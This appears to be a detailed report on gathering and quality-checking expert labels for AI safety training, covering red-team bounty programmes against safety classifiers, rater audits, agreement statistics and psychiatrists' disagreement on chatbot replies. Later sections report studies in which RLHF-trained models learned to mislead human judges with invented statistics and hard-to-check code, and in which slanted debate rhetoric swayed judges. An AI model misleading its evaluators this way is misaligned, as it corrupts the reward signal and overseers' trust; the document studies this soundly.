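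Successful attacks on Anthropic's older system exposed a design flaw. The system checked questions and answers separately, so the researchers replaced it with a classifier that reads each answer together with its question. They set the sensitivity of one classifier so that it would catch the vast majority of attacks from earlier internal testing. They also kept about 7,000 exchanges as a test set, drawn only from people whose attacks had never entered the training data. One person's attacks resemble each other, so a classifier trained on some of them could pass a test on the others by recognising a familiar style. The later programme also told participants how Anthropic would store and use their work, and required them to record how they had developed each attack.

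A bounty probably wouldn't work as well for the hopeless-user fault. A model can check whether an answer contains a forbidden recipe, but it takes a clinician to judge whether a reply has drifted into agreeing with despair, so the developer couldn't settle claims quickly. The developer would also be paying strangers by results to act out suicidal feelings for hours. It makes more sense to pay clinicians by the hour to play users like the patients they see in practice. If one long conversation takes 40 minutes, ten clinicians working ten hours each would produce 150 of them.

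### How long the data stays useful

Some data loses value as the model changes, and some only when the policy or the users change. Mo and colleagues trained four existing classifiers on their labels and measured F1, a score out of 100 that combines the share of unsafe conversations a classifier catches with the share of its alarms that are right. On new conversations from the same sources, all four scored between 90 and 92. On two sources absent from the training data, they scored between 37 and 66. Part of the drop may come from unsafe conversations being rarer in those sources, which lowers F1 even if the classifier is no worse. A developer still can't assume that labels collected last year cover how people use the model now.

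Old labels can still be used, though. When Mo and colleagues introduced new kinds of harm one at a time, retraining a single classifier on each made it worse at telling the kinds apart. Training a separate small classifier for each kind avoided most of that loss. They left the existing classifiers unchanged and retrained only the component that chooses the classifier for each conversation, using a fifth of the data.

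In the table below, the times for GDPval and the bounty come from those projects. The other times are assumptions, and the last column is a rough judgement.

| Kind of data | Expert time per item | What makes it go out of date | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | About 30 minutes | A change of policy, or a model that already writes better answers | Months |
| Preference comparison | 5 minutes for a short exchange, 20 for a long one | Each retraining, because the model's answers change | Weeks |
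| Rubric for one conversation | About 30 minutes | New clinical guidance or a change of policy | A year or more |
| Reusable rubric criterion | Several hours of senior experts' time, mostly discussion | The same, plus tricks that the model learns in order to score well | Months, with additions after each round of training |
| Expert comparison of long work (GDPval) | Over an hour | Each new model | At the next release |
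| Classifier label | 1 to 3 minutes | New kinds of harmful conversation | Months, or days if attackers change methods |
| Role-played red-team conversation | About 40 minutes | A corrected model that no longer fails on it | Weeks as a source of new failures, years as a check that the fault hasn't returned |
| Bounty report (first Constitutional Classifiers programme) | About 42 hours of attackers' time | Any change to the safeguards | Weeks as a measure of safety, longer as test material |

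## Checking the quality of expert labels

Suppose 170 clinicians have started on the 10,000 comparisons for the hopeless-user fault, with two judging each pair of replies. Some will misread a conversation, some will rush at the end of a long evening, and a few may paste the exchange into another chatbot and copy its verdict. The developer can't recheck every label, because the senior psychiatrists who could do it have the least time, so it has to combine less time-consuming checks that each miss some errors.

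### The entry test and gold items

The 100-answer paid trial admits about 91% of the stronger candidates and 16% of the weaker ones, so the quality of the admitted pool depends on who applies as well as on the test. If half the candidates are from the weaker group, about 15% of the people admitted are too. If three quarters are from the weaker group, that share rises to about 35%.

Raters know they are being watched during a trial, so developers also check their later work by mixing gold items into ordinary tasks. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* that a gold item needs an unambiguous answer and has to look like the rest of the work. In a test with 90 raters on Prolific, they compared realistic preference pairs that had clear answers with items that told the rater which option to select. Missing a realistic item was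 a better predictor of poor work elsewhere, presumably because even someone who is skimming notices an instruction.

The same paper models raters who work out the least effort that will still earn a bonus. As the developer adds gold items, the result of the check becomes more predictable, so these raters can aim closer to the pass mark. If the bonus requires 75%, the developer should expect work of about that standard, so it should set the pass mark at the standard it wants. This is a mathematical result about self-interested raters, and real clinicians may care about the quality of their work beyond earning the bonus.

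To find gold items cheaply, the researchers suggest taking the pairs on which an existing reward model is most confident and having experts remove the doubtful ones. On most of the six datasets they tried, the model's choices on its most confident tenth of pairs matched human labels more than 90% of the time. Such pairs work for testing attention, but the hopeless-user fault probably involves replies that reward models misjudge, such as a warm one that includes "maybe you're right". Senior psychiatrists therefore have to write some of the gold items.

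The paper recommends using a few tens of gold items, up to a hundred, since a very small set is easier to game. This is hard when experts work slowly. A clinician who spends 20 minutes on each comparison and works five hours a week judges 15 pairs a week. If one in ten is a gold item, getting through 30 of them takes 20 weeks, while a full-time generalist judging short exchanges would take about three days. With clinicians, it makes sense to put most of the gold items in the first two weeks and to count those from the paid trial as well.

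Experts also have to decide how exact a match to require. *Play Favorites* (2025), a study of bias in models that grade text, had a separate team of experts rate its gold items three times and accepted any rating from the lowest to the highest. This is fair to raters but lenient where the experts disagree. If they gave 2, 3 and 5 on a five-point scale, only a 1 would count as wrong. The study also planted answers designed to deserve low ratings, removed raters who repeatedly missed them and reassigned their work. Accuracy on the planted answers ended above 97%, but removing the people who failed would raise that figure even if nobody else improved.

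*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a large international collection of preferences and reports removing more than 350 raters who failed several checks. Attention tests made up 9.4% of the tasks in its training phase. The study also checked raters in groups of 500 who shared a country and a language. A group check could expose a mistranslated instruction, which would make hundreds of careful raters fail in the same way.

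### Agreement and Cohen's kappa

Having two clinicians judge the same item is useful even when nobody knows the right answer. The obvious measure is how often they agree, but when one label is much more common than the other, two people can agree often by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two clinicians each mark 1,000 replies as acceptable or bad and agree on 750. If both call half the replies bad, chance alone would give 50% agreement, and kappa is 0.25 ÷ 0.5, or 0.50. If both call 15% bad, chance agreement is 0.15 × 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.85, or 74.5%, and kappa is 0.005 ÷ 0.255, or about 0.02. In the second case, each clinician flagged 150 replies, but only 25 were the same ones, and chance would have produced 22 or 23. The other 725 agreements were on replies both marked acceptable.

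Most safety data looks like the 15% case, because most replies are fine. Kappa also has a weakness here, because it changes with the mix of items even when the raters don't change. Two clinicians who are each right 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently will agree on 82% of items whatever the mix. If half the replies are bad, their kappa is 0.64, but if 5% are bad, it is about 0.25. They would meet a fixed target of 0.6 on the first set and miss it on the second. *Play Favorites* reports raw agreement alongside a chance-corrected measure for this reason. A developer should do the same, and also count how many of the replies flagged by one clinician were also flagged by the other.

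Kappa is simpler to compute for preference comparisons. If the two replies appear in random order, chance agreement is 50%, so kappa is twice the raw agreement minus one. The GDPval graders' 71% agreement gives a kappa of 0.42. Some of the remaining disagreement is legitimate difference of opinion, which quality checks should not try to remove.

### Votes and senior reviewers

If three raters are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 90% of the time. All three are right on 51.2% of items (0.8³), and exactly two are right on 38.4% (3 × 0.8² × 0.2). A third rater can change the outcome only when the first two disagree, which happens on 32% of items. Calling in the third rater only for those items gives the same result and takes an average of 2.32 judgements per item instead of three.

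Sending those disputes to a senior psychiatrist works better. If she is right 95% of the time, about 94% of the final labels are correct. She should read the two replies before she sees who chose which, and write down her reasons so they can be added to everyone's instructions.

These calculations depend on raters making different mistakes, and often they won't. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025), a paper on training with noisy labels, models the chance of a wrong label as depending on the content of the replies. Suppose 15% of the pairs contain a misleading reply, such as a kind one that quietly accepts the user's despair, and every rater labels those pairs wrongly. On the other pairs, each rater is right 94% of the time. Each is still right about 80% of the time overall, but a majority of three now reaches only 84%, and adding more raters can't raise that past 85%. The senior psychiatrist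 can't correct the errors on the misleading pairs either, because the raters all agree on them and she never sees them.

### Daily audits

An audit therefore has to sample at random from all finished work, including the items on which everyone agreed. Suppose a senior clinician checks 30 labels from each batch and sends the batch back if six or more are wrong. A batch with 25% of its labels wrong will fail about 80% of the time, and one with 10% wrong about 7% of the time. At ten minutes per label, the check takes five hours per batch. Mo and colleagues give no error rates from their daily audits of GuardZoo, so it is hard to judge how many errors the audits caught.

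Auditors also need something to read besides the label. Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, for the technology site 404 Media, that contractors on OpenAI's Project Lily have to summarise what they think the user is asking before they rate the replies. A reviewer can see from a wrong summary that the rater misunderstood the conversation, which wouldn't be clear from the score alone.

Raters can defend a choice fluently without having made it carefully, so their written reasons are weaker evidence of careful judgment than they look. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people on Prolific compare pairs of answers and explain their choices. On four of each person's 20 trials, the explanation page presented the answer they had rejected as their choice. Participants didn't object in 91% of these 200 trials, and some praised the rejected answer in detail. Psychiatrists judging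 a suicidal conversation might do better, since these participants were laypeople reading short, general answers and could no longer see each pair side by side.

Models can do some of the auditing if they judge without seeing the rater's label. Wu also had language models choose between two answers, then told them that the other answer was much better and that they should reconsider. Across 13 models, the median rate of switching was 91%. A model asked to check the label "the clinician preferred reply B" may defer to it in a similar way.

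Some label errors come from software rather than raters. Wu mentions a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. After correction, nearly half of its examples had a different preferred answer, and people found the bug only by reading the data months after its release. Checking 20 finished records a day to confirm that the stored label matches what the rater clicked would catch a fault like this.

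### A reliability score for each rater

A majority vote counts every rater equally, while the Dawid-Skene method also considers how reliable each rater seems, even when nobody knows the true answers. Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published it in 1979 to estimate errors in patient records. The method starts by treating the majority label on each item as correct. It then estimates how often each rater calls a good reply bad, or a bad one good, and recalculates the labels, giving more weight to the raters with fewer errors. The new labels affect the error estimates, so it repeats both steps until the results barely change.

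For example, suppose one clinician is right 90% of the time, and two others, who are each right 70% of the time, disagree with her. If she is right, the chance of this split is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.081. If she is wrong, it is 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.049. If both answers were equally likely to begin with, she is right about 62% of the time, so the method chooses her answer over the majority's. A rater who always picks the worse answer is also useful, because the method can learn to reverse their labels.

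The method assumes that raters make independent mistakes, so it fails when they share an error. If eight out of ten clinicians accept a warm reply that agrees with the user's despair, the method marks the other two as unreliable and gives their votes less weight on other items. The best clinicians in the pool could end up with the worst scores. Including gold items with fixed answers reduces this risk, and a senior psychiatrist should read some of a low scorer's work before anyone removes that person from the pool.

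Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose a cheaper score for chatbot users who are asked to choose between two answers. The answers come from two models, one stronger than the other, and the method looks only at how often each user picks the stronger one:

P(user picks the stronger model's answer) = 1/2 + attentiveness × (win rate − 1/2)

The win rate is how often fully attentive people prefer the stronger model. Attentiveness runs from 0 to 1. If the win rate is 70%, a user with attentiveness 1 picks the stronger model 70% of the time, and a user with attentiveness 0, who clicks at random, picks it half the time. The developer has to know the win rate beforehand, because a user who picks the stronger model 60% of the time could be fully attentive if the win rate is 60% or barely attentive if it is 100%. Cai and Li suggest estimating the win rate by having experts label a few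 tens of pairs.

A developer could score clinicians in this way by showing them replies from the faulty chatbot and the corrected one, but filtering the safety data by that score would be a mistake. If the correction made some replies worse, the clinicians who noticed would pick the faulty chatbot's replies more often, and the developer would discard their labels as careless.

### Training with and without a batch

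A developer can also test a batch of labels by training one reward model with it and one without, then comparing the two on pairs of replies where senior clinicians have already agreed which is better. Accuracy, the obvious measure, is a poor way to detect bad labels. It is how often a model gives the better reply the higher score.

Wu trained reward models of 86 million and 2 billion parameters on the comparisons that Anthropic released in 2022, after swapping the preferred and rejected answers in a random share of them. Swapping 10% of the labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy by only 0.9 points. The average gap between the scores of the better and worse answers, which later training relies on, shrank much faster. For the smaller model, the gap halved when about 16% of the labels were swapped, and for the larger one, when about 33% were. As more labels were swapped, the scores tracked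 the length of the answer more closely.

Which labels are wrong matters as much as how many. When Wu swapped the labels on the 30% of pairs that were closest in quality, the gap almost disappeared, while swapping the 30% with the clearest difference left most of it. A tired clinician is also most likely to mislabel the close pairs. Wu also had the reward models pick the best of up to 64 answers to each prompt. A model trained with half its labels swapped picked no better than chance, yet the scores it gave its picks kept rising, so a developer watching those scores would have seen steady progress.

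*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports milder harm. Average accuracy on a standard benchmark for reward models fell from 84% to 76% when half the training labels were random. A random label is right about half the time, so this is roughly equivalent to swapping a quarter of the labels. Accuracy on the benchmark's safety questions fell less, perhaps because those preferences are clearer. The hopeless-user fault involves much closer calls, so this result may not apply to it.

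*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the preferences in Anthropic's dataset are noisy, and argues that reinforcement learning amplifies such errors. The estimate probably includes many pairs that were too close to call, because if 39% were simply wrong, Wu's models should have learned very little from that data even before any swapping.

For a suspicious batch, the developer should compare the score gaps and the link with length as well as accuracy. It should also train each version several times from different random starting points. Wu found that this detected swapped labels even when only 10% were swapped, and it takes modest compute for a small reward model. A batch can also lower accuracy because it contains difficult new cases, so somebody has to read the pairs on which the two models differ before discarding the batch.

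### Undisclosed AI use, spam and sabotage

Some bad labels come from people who aren't trying to give good ones. For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects and obtained internal documents. Two of the three said people had lost their work for using AI, and one said that "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught". Another admitted to using AI and shared what they presented as a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Mercor, which employed two of the contractors, said its contracts prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it removes anyone it confirms has done so. These accounts are anonymous and give no rate, so they show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

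The documents tell reviewers not to use AI detectors, which they consider unreliable, and not to use AI themselves, even for grammar or translation. Reviewers look for repetitive words, AI-style punctuation and very fast work, and judge the overall pattern. The ban on detectors makes sense. If 50 of 1,000 raters used AI, a detector that caught 40 of them but also flagged 5% of the honest raters would wrongly accuse about 48 people. Judging by style has a similar problem, since a clinician writing in a second language may also repeat words. Reviewers are also not allowed to tell raters why they are under suspicion, which makes cheating harder but also makes it hard for honest raters to defend themselves.

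For a developer, the worst effect of hidden AI use is that experts make the same errors. If three clinicians each ask the same chatbot which reply is better, they will usually agree, which raises kappa. If that chatbot shares the trained model's tendency to agree with hopeless users, the data will teach the model the fault it was meant to correct. By contrast, openly supervised AI use produced the most useful data in the Skywork experiments. A developer could offer clinicians an approved tool, record its answers and collect some judgements made without it for comparison.

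A fourth contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, told Cox that they sometimes chose at random and sometimes picked the worst answer on purpose. According to International Business Times, the contractor doubted that this made much difference among hundreds of raters but added that "it does feel like I'm getting paid to make AI worse". The doubt is reasonable for a large pool, since one saboteur among 200 raters spoils 0.5% of the labels. One among a dozen psychiatrists would spoil about 8%, and would probably know which pairs are close calls.

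A saboteur who always picks the worse answer is easy to find. Two honest raters who are each right 80% of the time agree on 68% of pairs, but the saboteur agrees with such a rater on only 20%. Someone clicking at random agrees on 50%, which takes longer to notice, and someone who works carefully on most days and clicks at random on others may never stand out.

Ordinary spam is harder to document. Liu, Cai and colleagues quote one anonymous Reddit post, in which a user claimed to have earned almost $2,000 on Outlier, Scale's platform, and complained that people there "tried to cheat and scam the system". Vendors know how many accounts they close for cheating, and a developer could ask for that number before signing a contract.

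### When the experts' answer key is wrong

Gold items, audits and adjudication all assume that the senior experts are right, but even carefully made expert material can contain many errors. In June 2026 Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems written by mathematicians, released a corrected version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The hardest tier now has 43 problems, down from 50 at launch. The 42% is the share of problems that contained an error, so models' scores may have been off by much less.

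SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real software faults. Software developers screened its tasks by hand before OpenAI released it in 2024. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 tasks, 27.6% of the set, that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them, or about 82, had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions, so at least 16% of all the tasks were faulty. The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited tasks where it expected to find faults. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training.

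A developer can copy OpenAI's approach by auditing the gold items that its best clinicians often miss. It should also audit some items that everyone passes, since an item won't look difficult if most people make the same mistake as the answer key. Even a few errors matter when pay depends on the score. If 10 of 100 gold answers are wrong, a perfect clinician scores 90, and a rater who has learned to match the key, including its errors, can score higher.

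### What breaks first when the pool grows

As the number of clinicians grows, the senior reviewers run out of time first. A dozen of them, each working ten hours a week and taking ten minutes per item, can review 720 items a week. If two clinicians judge each pair, 170 clinicians complete about 1,275 comparisons a week. If the two disagree on 32% of these, there are 408 disputes, and the seniors can settle them all and still audit about 300 other judgements. With 1,000 clinicians, there are 2,400 disputes a week. The seniors can settle fewer than a third of them and have no time left for random audits, which are the only check in this sequence that would catch errors the clinicians share.

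The scores for individual raters are the next to become unreliable. Including rework, each of the 170 clinicians makes about 141 judgements, of which 14 would be gold items, while each of the 1,000 makes about 24, with two or three gold items. Someone clicking at random has about a 15% chance of picking the better reply at least 15 times in 24 comparisons, so careless raters can finish the job before anyone identifies them. If the vendor has had to advertise more widely, a larger share of the raters who pass the entry test will also be weak.

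The effects appear in the data in different ways, and several of them look like good news.

| What the developer sees | Likely cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on gold items rise, but agreement on ordinary items doesn't | Raters have learned to recognise the gold items, or are sharing answers | Scores on new gold items that nobody has seen |
| Agreement rises while time per item falls | Raters are using the same chatbot, or copying each other | Whether the written reasons resemble one another, and how the raters judge a few pairs on a live call |
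| Agreement falls mainly among recent recruits | Onboarding was too short, or the new candidates are weaker | Their first 20 judgements, against those of earlier recruits |
| One vendor's or one country's raters differ from everyone else | A mistranslated instruction, or local advice that contradicts the policy | The instructions those raters actually received |
| Seniors overturn fewer labels as their backlog grows | They are approving work without reading it properly | Whether they catch known errors planted in their own queue |
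| The reward model's accuracy holds steady, but its score gaps shrink | More mistakes on close calls | A fresh sample of close pairs, judged by seniors |

If the seniors start missing planted errors, the developer should slow the flow of new work until they catch up, even though the clinicians are ready to continue. Letting the most reliable clinicians settle routine disputes would shorten the seniors' queue.

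## When experts disagree or cannot tell

Sending a dispute to a senior psychiatrist makes sense if one of the two clinicians has made a mistake, but sometimes neither has. For example, one may want the chatbot to remind a suicidal user that it isn't a professional, while the other thinks the reminder would end the conversation. Hiring more clinicians doesn't resolve such disagreements or prevent cases where every clinician approves a wrong reply because it looks better than it is.

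### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

The best evidence of disagreement among experts comes from a study by Jafari and colleagues, in which three psychiatrists graded 360 chatbot replies. The psychiatrists first practised scoring together for 90 minutes. Each then scored every reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including empathy, correctness and severity of potential harm, without knowing which model had written it.

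The researchers measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, an estimate of the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between the replies. It is 1 if the psychiatrists always give the same score, and close to 0 if a score depends mostly on who gave it. By a common convention, anything below 0.40 is poor. Across the eight factors, it ranged from 0.087 for boundaries, meaning how clearly a reply explained the limits of an AI, to 0.295 for active listening. With all factors pooled, it was 0.269, so about 27% of the variation came from the replies and the rest from the psychiatrists or from error.

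The three psychiatrists disagreed more about replies that risked supporting suicidal thoughts than about any other kind except those that risked reinforcing hallucinations. Their scores lay on average 0.598 points from their mean for the suicide replies, 0.602 for the hallucination replies and 0.461 for replies about ADHD. The gap between suicide and ADHD is probably not due to chance, but it is modest, and the psychiatrists disagreed noticeably on every subject. For scale, the average deviation is 0.44 for scores of 4, 4 and 5, and 0.67 for scores of 3, 4 and 5.

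The psychiatrists' disagreement about boundaries followed a pattern. Psychiatrist C scored 332 of the 360 replies as 2. Psychiatrist A scored 170 replies as 4, and C had scored 163 of those as 2. In interviews afterwards, C explained that a reply earned a high mark only if it reminded users that they were talking to an AI and not a professional, since a chatbot can't know how isolated someone is or whom they could turn to. For A, it was enough that the reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

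The psychiatrists also described different priorities in their interviews. Psychiatrist A first asked of any reply, "could this hurt someone?" Psychiatrist B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and considered a safe reply a failure if it was so cold that the person closed the chat. Psychiatrist C emphasized culture, because a reply that suits one community may be wrong for another. All three approaches exist in ordinary psychiatric practice.

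Jafari and colleagues conclude that C saw more danger in the replies than the others did, but this is shaky because they describe the scale inconsistently. They write that 5 is the best score on every factor, but later that higher scores on the harm factors mean more harm. C's average of 4.73 on severity of harm could therefore mean that C thought nearly all the replies were safe or that nearly all were dangerous. The replies came from mainstream chatbots, which makes the first reading more plausible. The boundaries result doesn't depend on which reading is right.

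The psychiatrists also disagreed more about some models than others. On boundaries, they disagreed most about GPT-5's replies, with an average deviation of 0.921 points, compared with 0.758 for Grok-4's. A developer that has measured expert agreement on a faulty chatbot's replies should therefore measure it again after correcting the chatbot.

### Why other clinicians reached 0.77

Much higher agreement is possible on the same subject. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) tested VERA-MH, a public benchmark of how chatbots respond to users at risk of suicide. They simulated 90 conversations in which one language model played the user and another was the chatbot. Three clinicians rated each conversation on five questions, such as whether the chatbot asked directly about suicidal thoughts and whether it guided the user to human help. They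 could rate each question as best practice, suboptimal, high potential for harm, or not relevant.

The clinicians agreed with one another at 0.77 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but can handle more than two raters. GPT-4o, applying the same rubric, agreed with the clinicians' majority at 0.81, and three other models scored between 0.77 and 0.82.

Part of the gap between the two groups of clinicians must come from the rubric. Bentley and colleagues gave their clinicians a 30-item form that described specific behaviour, and the worst behaviour decided the rating. Anyone can check whether a chatbot named a crisis service. It is harder to say whether a reply deserves a 3 or a 4 for empathy, even with a written description of each score.

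The statistics also differ. Jafari and colleagues used a form of the intraclass correlation that is lower when one rater is consistently stricter than the others. Suppose one psychiatrist scores four replies 5, 4, 4 and 3, and another scores them 4, 3, 3 and 2. They rank the replies identically, but the correlation is only 0.57. It also falls when most replies are about equally good, because there is little real variation for the raters to agree on. Preference comparisons remove the effect of strictness, so a developer that collects them may find more agreement than the 0.087 to 0.295 range suggests. But they don't remove the difference between A's priorities and B's, and Jafari and colleagues didn't test comparisons.

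Agreement also depends on who the raters are. Bentley and colleagues' six clinicians all worked for Spring Health, the company that develops VERA-MH, and received feedback after every 30 conversations. The researchers acknowledge that sharing an employer may have raised agreement. Jafari and colleagues chose three psychiatrists who differed in specialty and theoretical approach, and with only three raters, one unusually strict rater affects every figure. A larger group did no better. Stanford's *Study exposes major flaw in AI mental health safety testing*, a university news article, reports that when the researchers polled more than 100 psychiatrists at a professional meeting, the answers on safety, empathy and correctness split almost evenly. The article doesn't give the questions, and the researchers may have chosen replies that they expected psychiatrists to disagree about.

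OpenAI's clinicians agreed 71 to 77% of the time on whether a reply about mental health, emotional reliance or suicide was desirable. OpenAI calls this agreement fair, but how far it exceeds chance depends on the share of replies that were undesirable, which OpenAI doesn't publish. With two options, chance alone gives at least 50% agreement. If half of the replies OpenAI tested were undesirable, its figures correspond to a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.42 to 0.54. If only a fifth were, the kappa is 0.09 to 0.28, about the same as the reliability Jafari and colleagues found. Bentley and colleagues' clinicians agreed in 83% of pairs, and chance would have given only about 28%, because they had four ratings to choose from and used them fairly evenly.

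Even with agreement of 0.77, at least one clinician dissented on about a quarter of the ratings. The most common disagreement was between best practice and high potential for harm, because a single item on the form could move a rating from one to the other. The model judges identified only 77% to 85% of the cases that the majority of clinicians rated as high potential for harm.

### What a tight rubric decides in advance

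The clearest example of a tight rubric helping raters agree is a study of replies to users with psychosis. Reese, Zeneli and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, wrote seven yes-or-no criteria with the help of five psychologists and psychiatrists, and rewrote any that raters disagreed on in a short trial. Two people then applied the criteria to 64 replies and reached a kappa of 0.80. Measured against the answers the two settled on, three model judges scored 0.75, 0.68 and 0.56. A majority vote of the three scored 0.74, about the same as the best model alone.

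Under these criteria, a reply is at fault if it questions the user's delusion, offers practical advice or encourages the user to keep talking. OpenAI has published an example of how it wants its model to reply to a user who believes aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The reply tells the user that no outside force can do this, suggests grounding exercises such as naming five things they can see, and invites them to keep talking. It would fail at least three of the seven criteria, even though clinicians advised both OpenAI and the team that wrote the criteria.

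A good rubric can therefore get people to apply one clinical view consistently, but that view can be wrong even when kappa is high. Bentley and colleagues recommend tightening the rubric with clearer definitions and finer questions, and running tests with clinicians from outside the company. They think clearer definitions are most needed for the question about guiding users to human help, on which clinicians disagreed 34% of the time.

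Jafari and colleagues doubt that more training or a senior adjudicator would have helped their psychiatrists. Longer discussion might only have taught the three to conform, and adjudication would have required someone to give up a defensible clinical position. They propose that each expert state a clinical approach before starting, that each rating be stored under that approach, and that reliability be reported separately for each factor. They also treat strong disagreement as a reason for the chatbot to behave more cautiously or for a person to review the case.

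Adding raters makes the average score more reliable but doesn't resolve the disagreement. The average of the three psychiatrists' scores had a reliability of 0.525, and the standard formula predicts 0.79 for an average of ten. That would look respectable, but it measures only how stable the average is. Suppose, with invented scores, that A, B and C give 4, 3 and 5 to a reply that says "I'm an AI, not a professional", and 4, 4 and 2 to the same reply without that sentence. The averages are 4.0 and 3.3, so training would push the chatbot to include the reminder every time, even though only C wanted it and B thought it made the reply worse. The rater with the strongest preference would set the policy without anyone at the company having decided that this should happen.

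The developer would do better to make that choice in the behaviour policy. Jafari and colleagues suggest that a crisis line could give more weight to clinicians whose approach matches its own work, but they concede that this fails for a general chatbot, whose developer can't know whether the next user is in danger. Somebody has to choose one rule for all users and write down why. The senior psychiatrist who settles disputes is then deciding what the developer will train for, and doesn't have to declare the other clinician wrong. The developer should still keep every original label. If it later changes the rule about reminders, it can recalculate the training labels from A's or C's scores within a day instead of paying clinicians to score everything again.

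In Jafari and colleagues' experiment, each psychiatrist scored each reply only once, so some of the disagreement could come from inconsistent scoring rather than differences in clinical philosophy. A developer could check this by mixing 30 earlier replies into each clinician's queue a week later, which would take each clinician about two and a half hours at five minutes per reply. If clinicians contradict their own earlier scores as often as they contradict their colleagues, the scores are noisy and extra raters will help. If they repeat their own scores but still differ from their colleagues, the developer has a policy decision to make.

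A model judge doesn't remove the need for this work, especially when the scale is loosely defined. In *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025), four models and three experts with psychiatric training scored replies on seven five-point scales. The models gave systematically higher scores than the experts. Their scores were reliable for how much guidance a reply offered, but less so for safety. The reliability figures are also based on each chatbot's average score over 1,000 conversations, so they don't show that a model judge could pick out a single dangerous reply.

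### Replies that look better than they are

Disagreement at least appears in the data, but a bad reply that fools every clinician doesn't.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is the classic demonstration. The researchers used ordinary RLHF to train small language models (7 billion parameters) on two tasks where they could check the right answer, and asked people to judge answers written before and after training. One task was answering questions about a long passage, with the model arguing for its choice, and the other was programming. For the passage task, they tried one reward model built from judgements of that task and another built from general chatbot preferences.

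| Task and source of reward | Rise in answers people accepted | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, judgements of the same task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' actual accuracy barely changed, so most of the apparent improvement was false. The judges weren't putting in less effort. They used the full three minutes on passages both times and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the earlier ones.

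The trained models had become better at defending wrong answers. They invented authoritative-sounding statistics and argued consistently for one choice, whereas the earlier models sometimes switched answers partway through. Their programs were harder to read, so people relied on a few simple tests they wrote themselves, which the programs passed. One such program passed only 26.8% of the official tests, while the earlier model's program passed 58.3% but failed the first test a person wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models improved and misled people far less, so the problem was the reward, not reinforcement learning itself.

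The result probably overstates the danger for a careful clinician. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,700 words), too long to read in three minutes, so people had to rely on the model's own argument and quotations. The judges were mostly teachers, writers, editors and students rather than specialists. But the models were small and are now old, and current chatbots write far more convincingly.

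In the case of the user who feels hopeless, clinicians would reward replies that ask about suicide and name a service. A chatbot trained on those choices could learn to name a helpline that closes at six in the evening or doesn't exist, and the reply would look right to any clinician who didn't look up the number. To catch this, instructions can require raters to check at least one factual claim outside the conversation. It is harder to guard against a chatbot that has learned to use the tone clinicians like.

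### Help from other models

Evaluators could use help, and developers can cheaply provide models that criticise answers, write tests or argue with each other. Such help improved the raters' work in the Skywork experiments, but Wen and colleagues noted that most research on these aids hadn't tested them on errors that mislead people. The newest experiments deal mainly with debate, in which two models argue for opposite answers and a judge decides.

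A single model adviser is risky. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) recruited people with mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 and had them judge factual claims. Among those with mainstream views, accuracy fell from 65.5% to 52.6% when a lone adviser argued against their initial view. Debate led to better judgements than a lone adviser. A model-written critique of one chatbot reply resembles the lone adviser, since the clinician reading it gets only one confident opinion.

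Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran a larger set of experiments, with 507 people, for *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They chose ten scientific and technical subjects that most people know little about, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules), and arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposite statements, each taking three turns of up to 100 words. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could be chance.

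Debate clearly corrected some false beliefs, but judges choosing between two statements were still wrong 42% of the time afterward, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Groups of judges whose votes the researchers weighted did better, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but their statistical test does not support this. Model judges improved less consistently. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop might be due to chance.

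Debate can also mislead. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people read two models arguing over who committed the crime in a detective story. The researchers rewrote one side's speeches to add jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or an early framing that the rest of the argument relied on. These changes moved judgements 8.6 points towards the rewritten side, whether it accused the culprit or an innocent person. The experiment was too small to establish which of the four styles worked. The researchers kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one of six model judges, which makes the effect larger than clumsy rhetoric would produce. But training also selects for whatever sways the judge, so this selection is a reasonable imitation of the risk.

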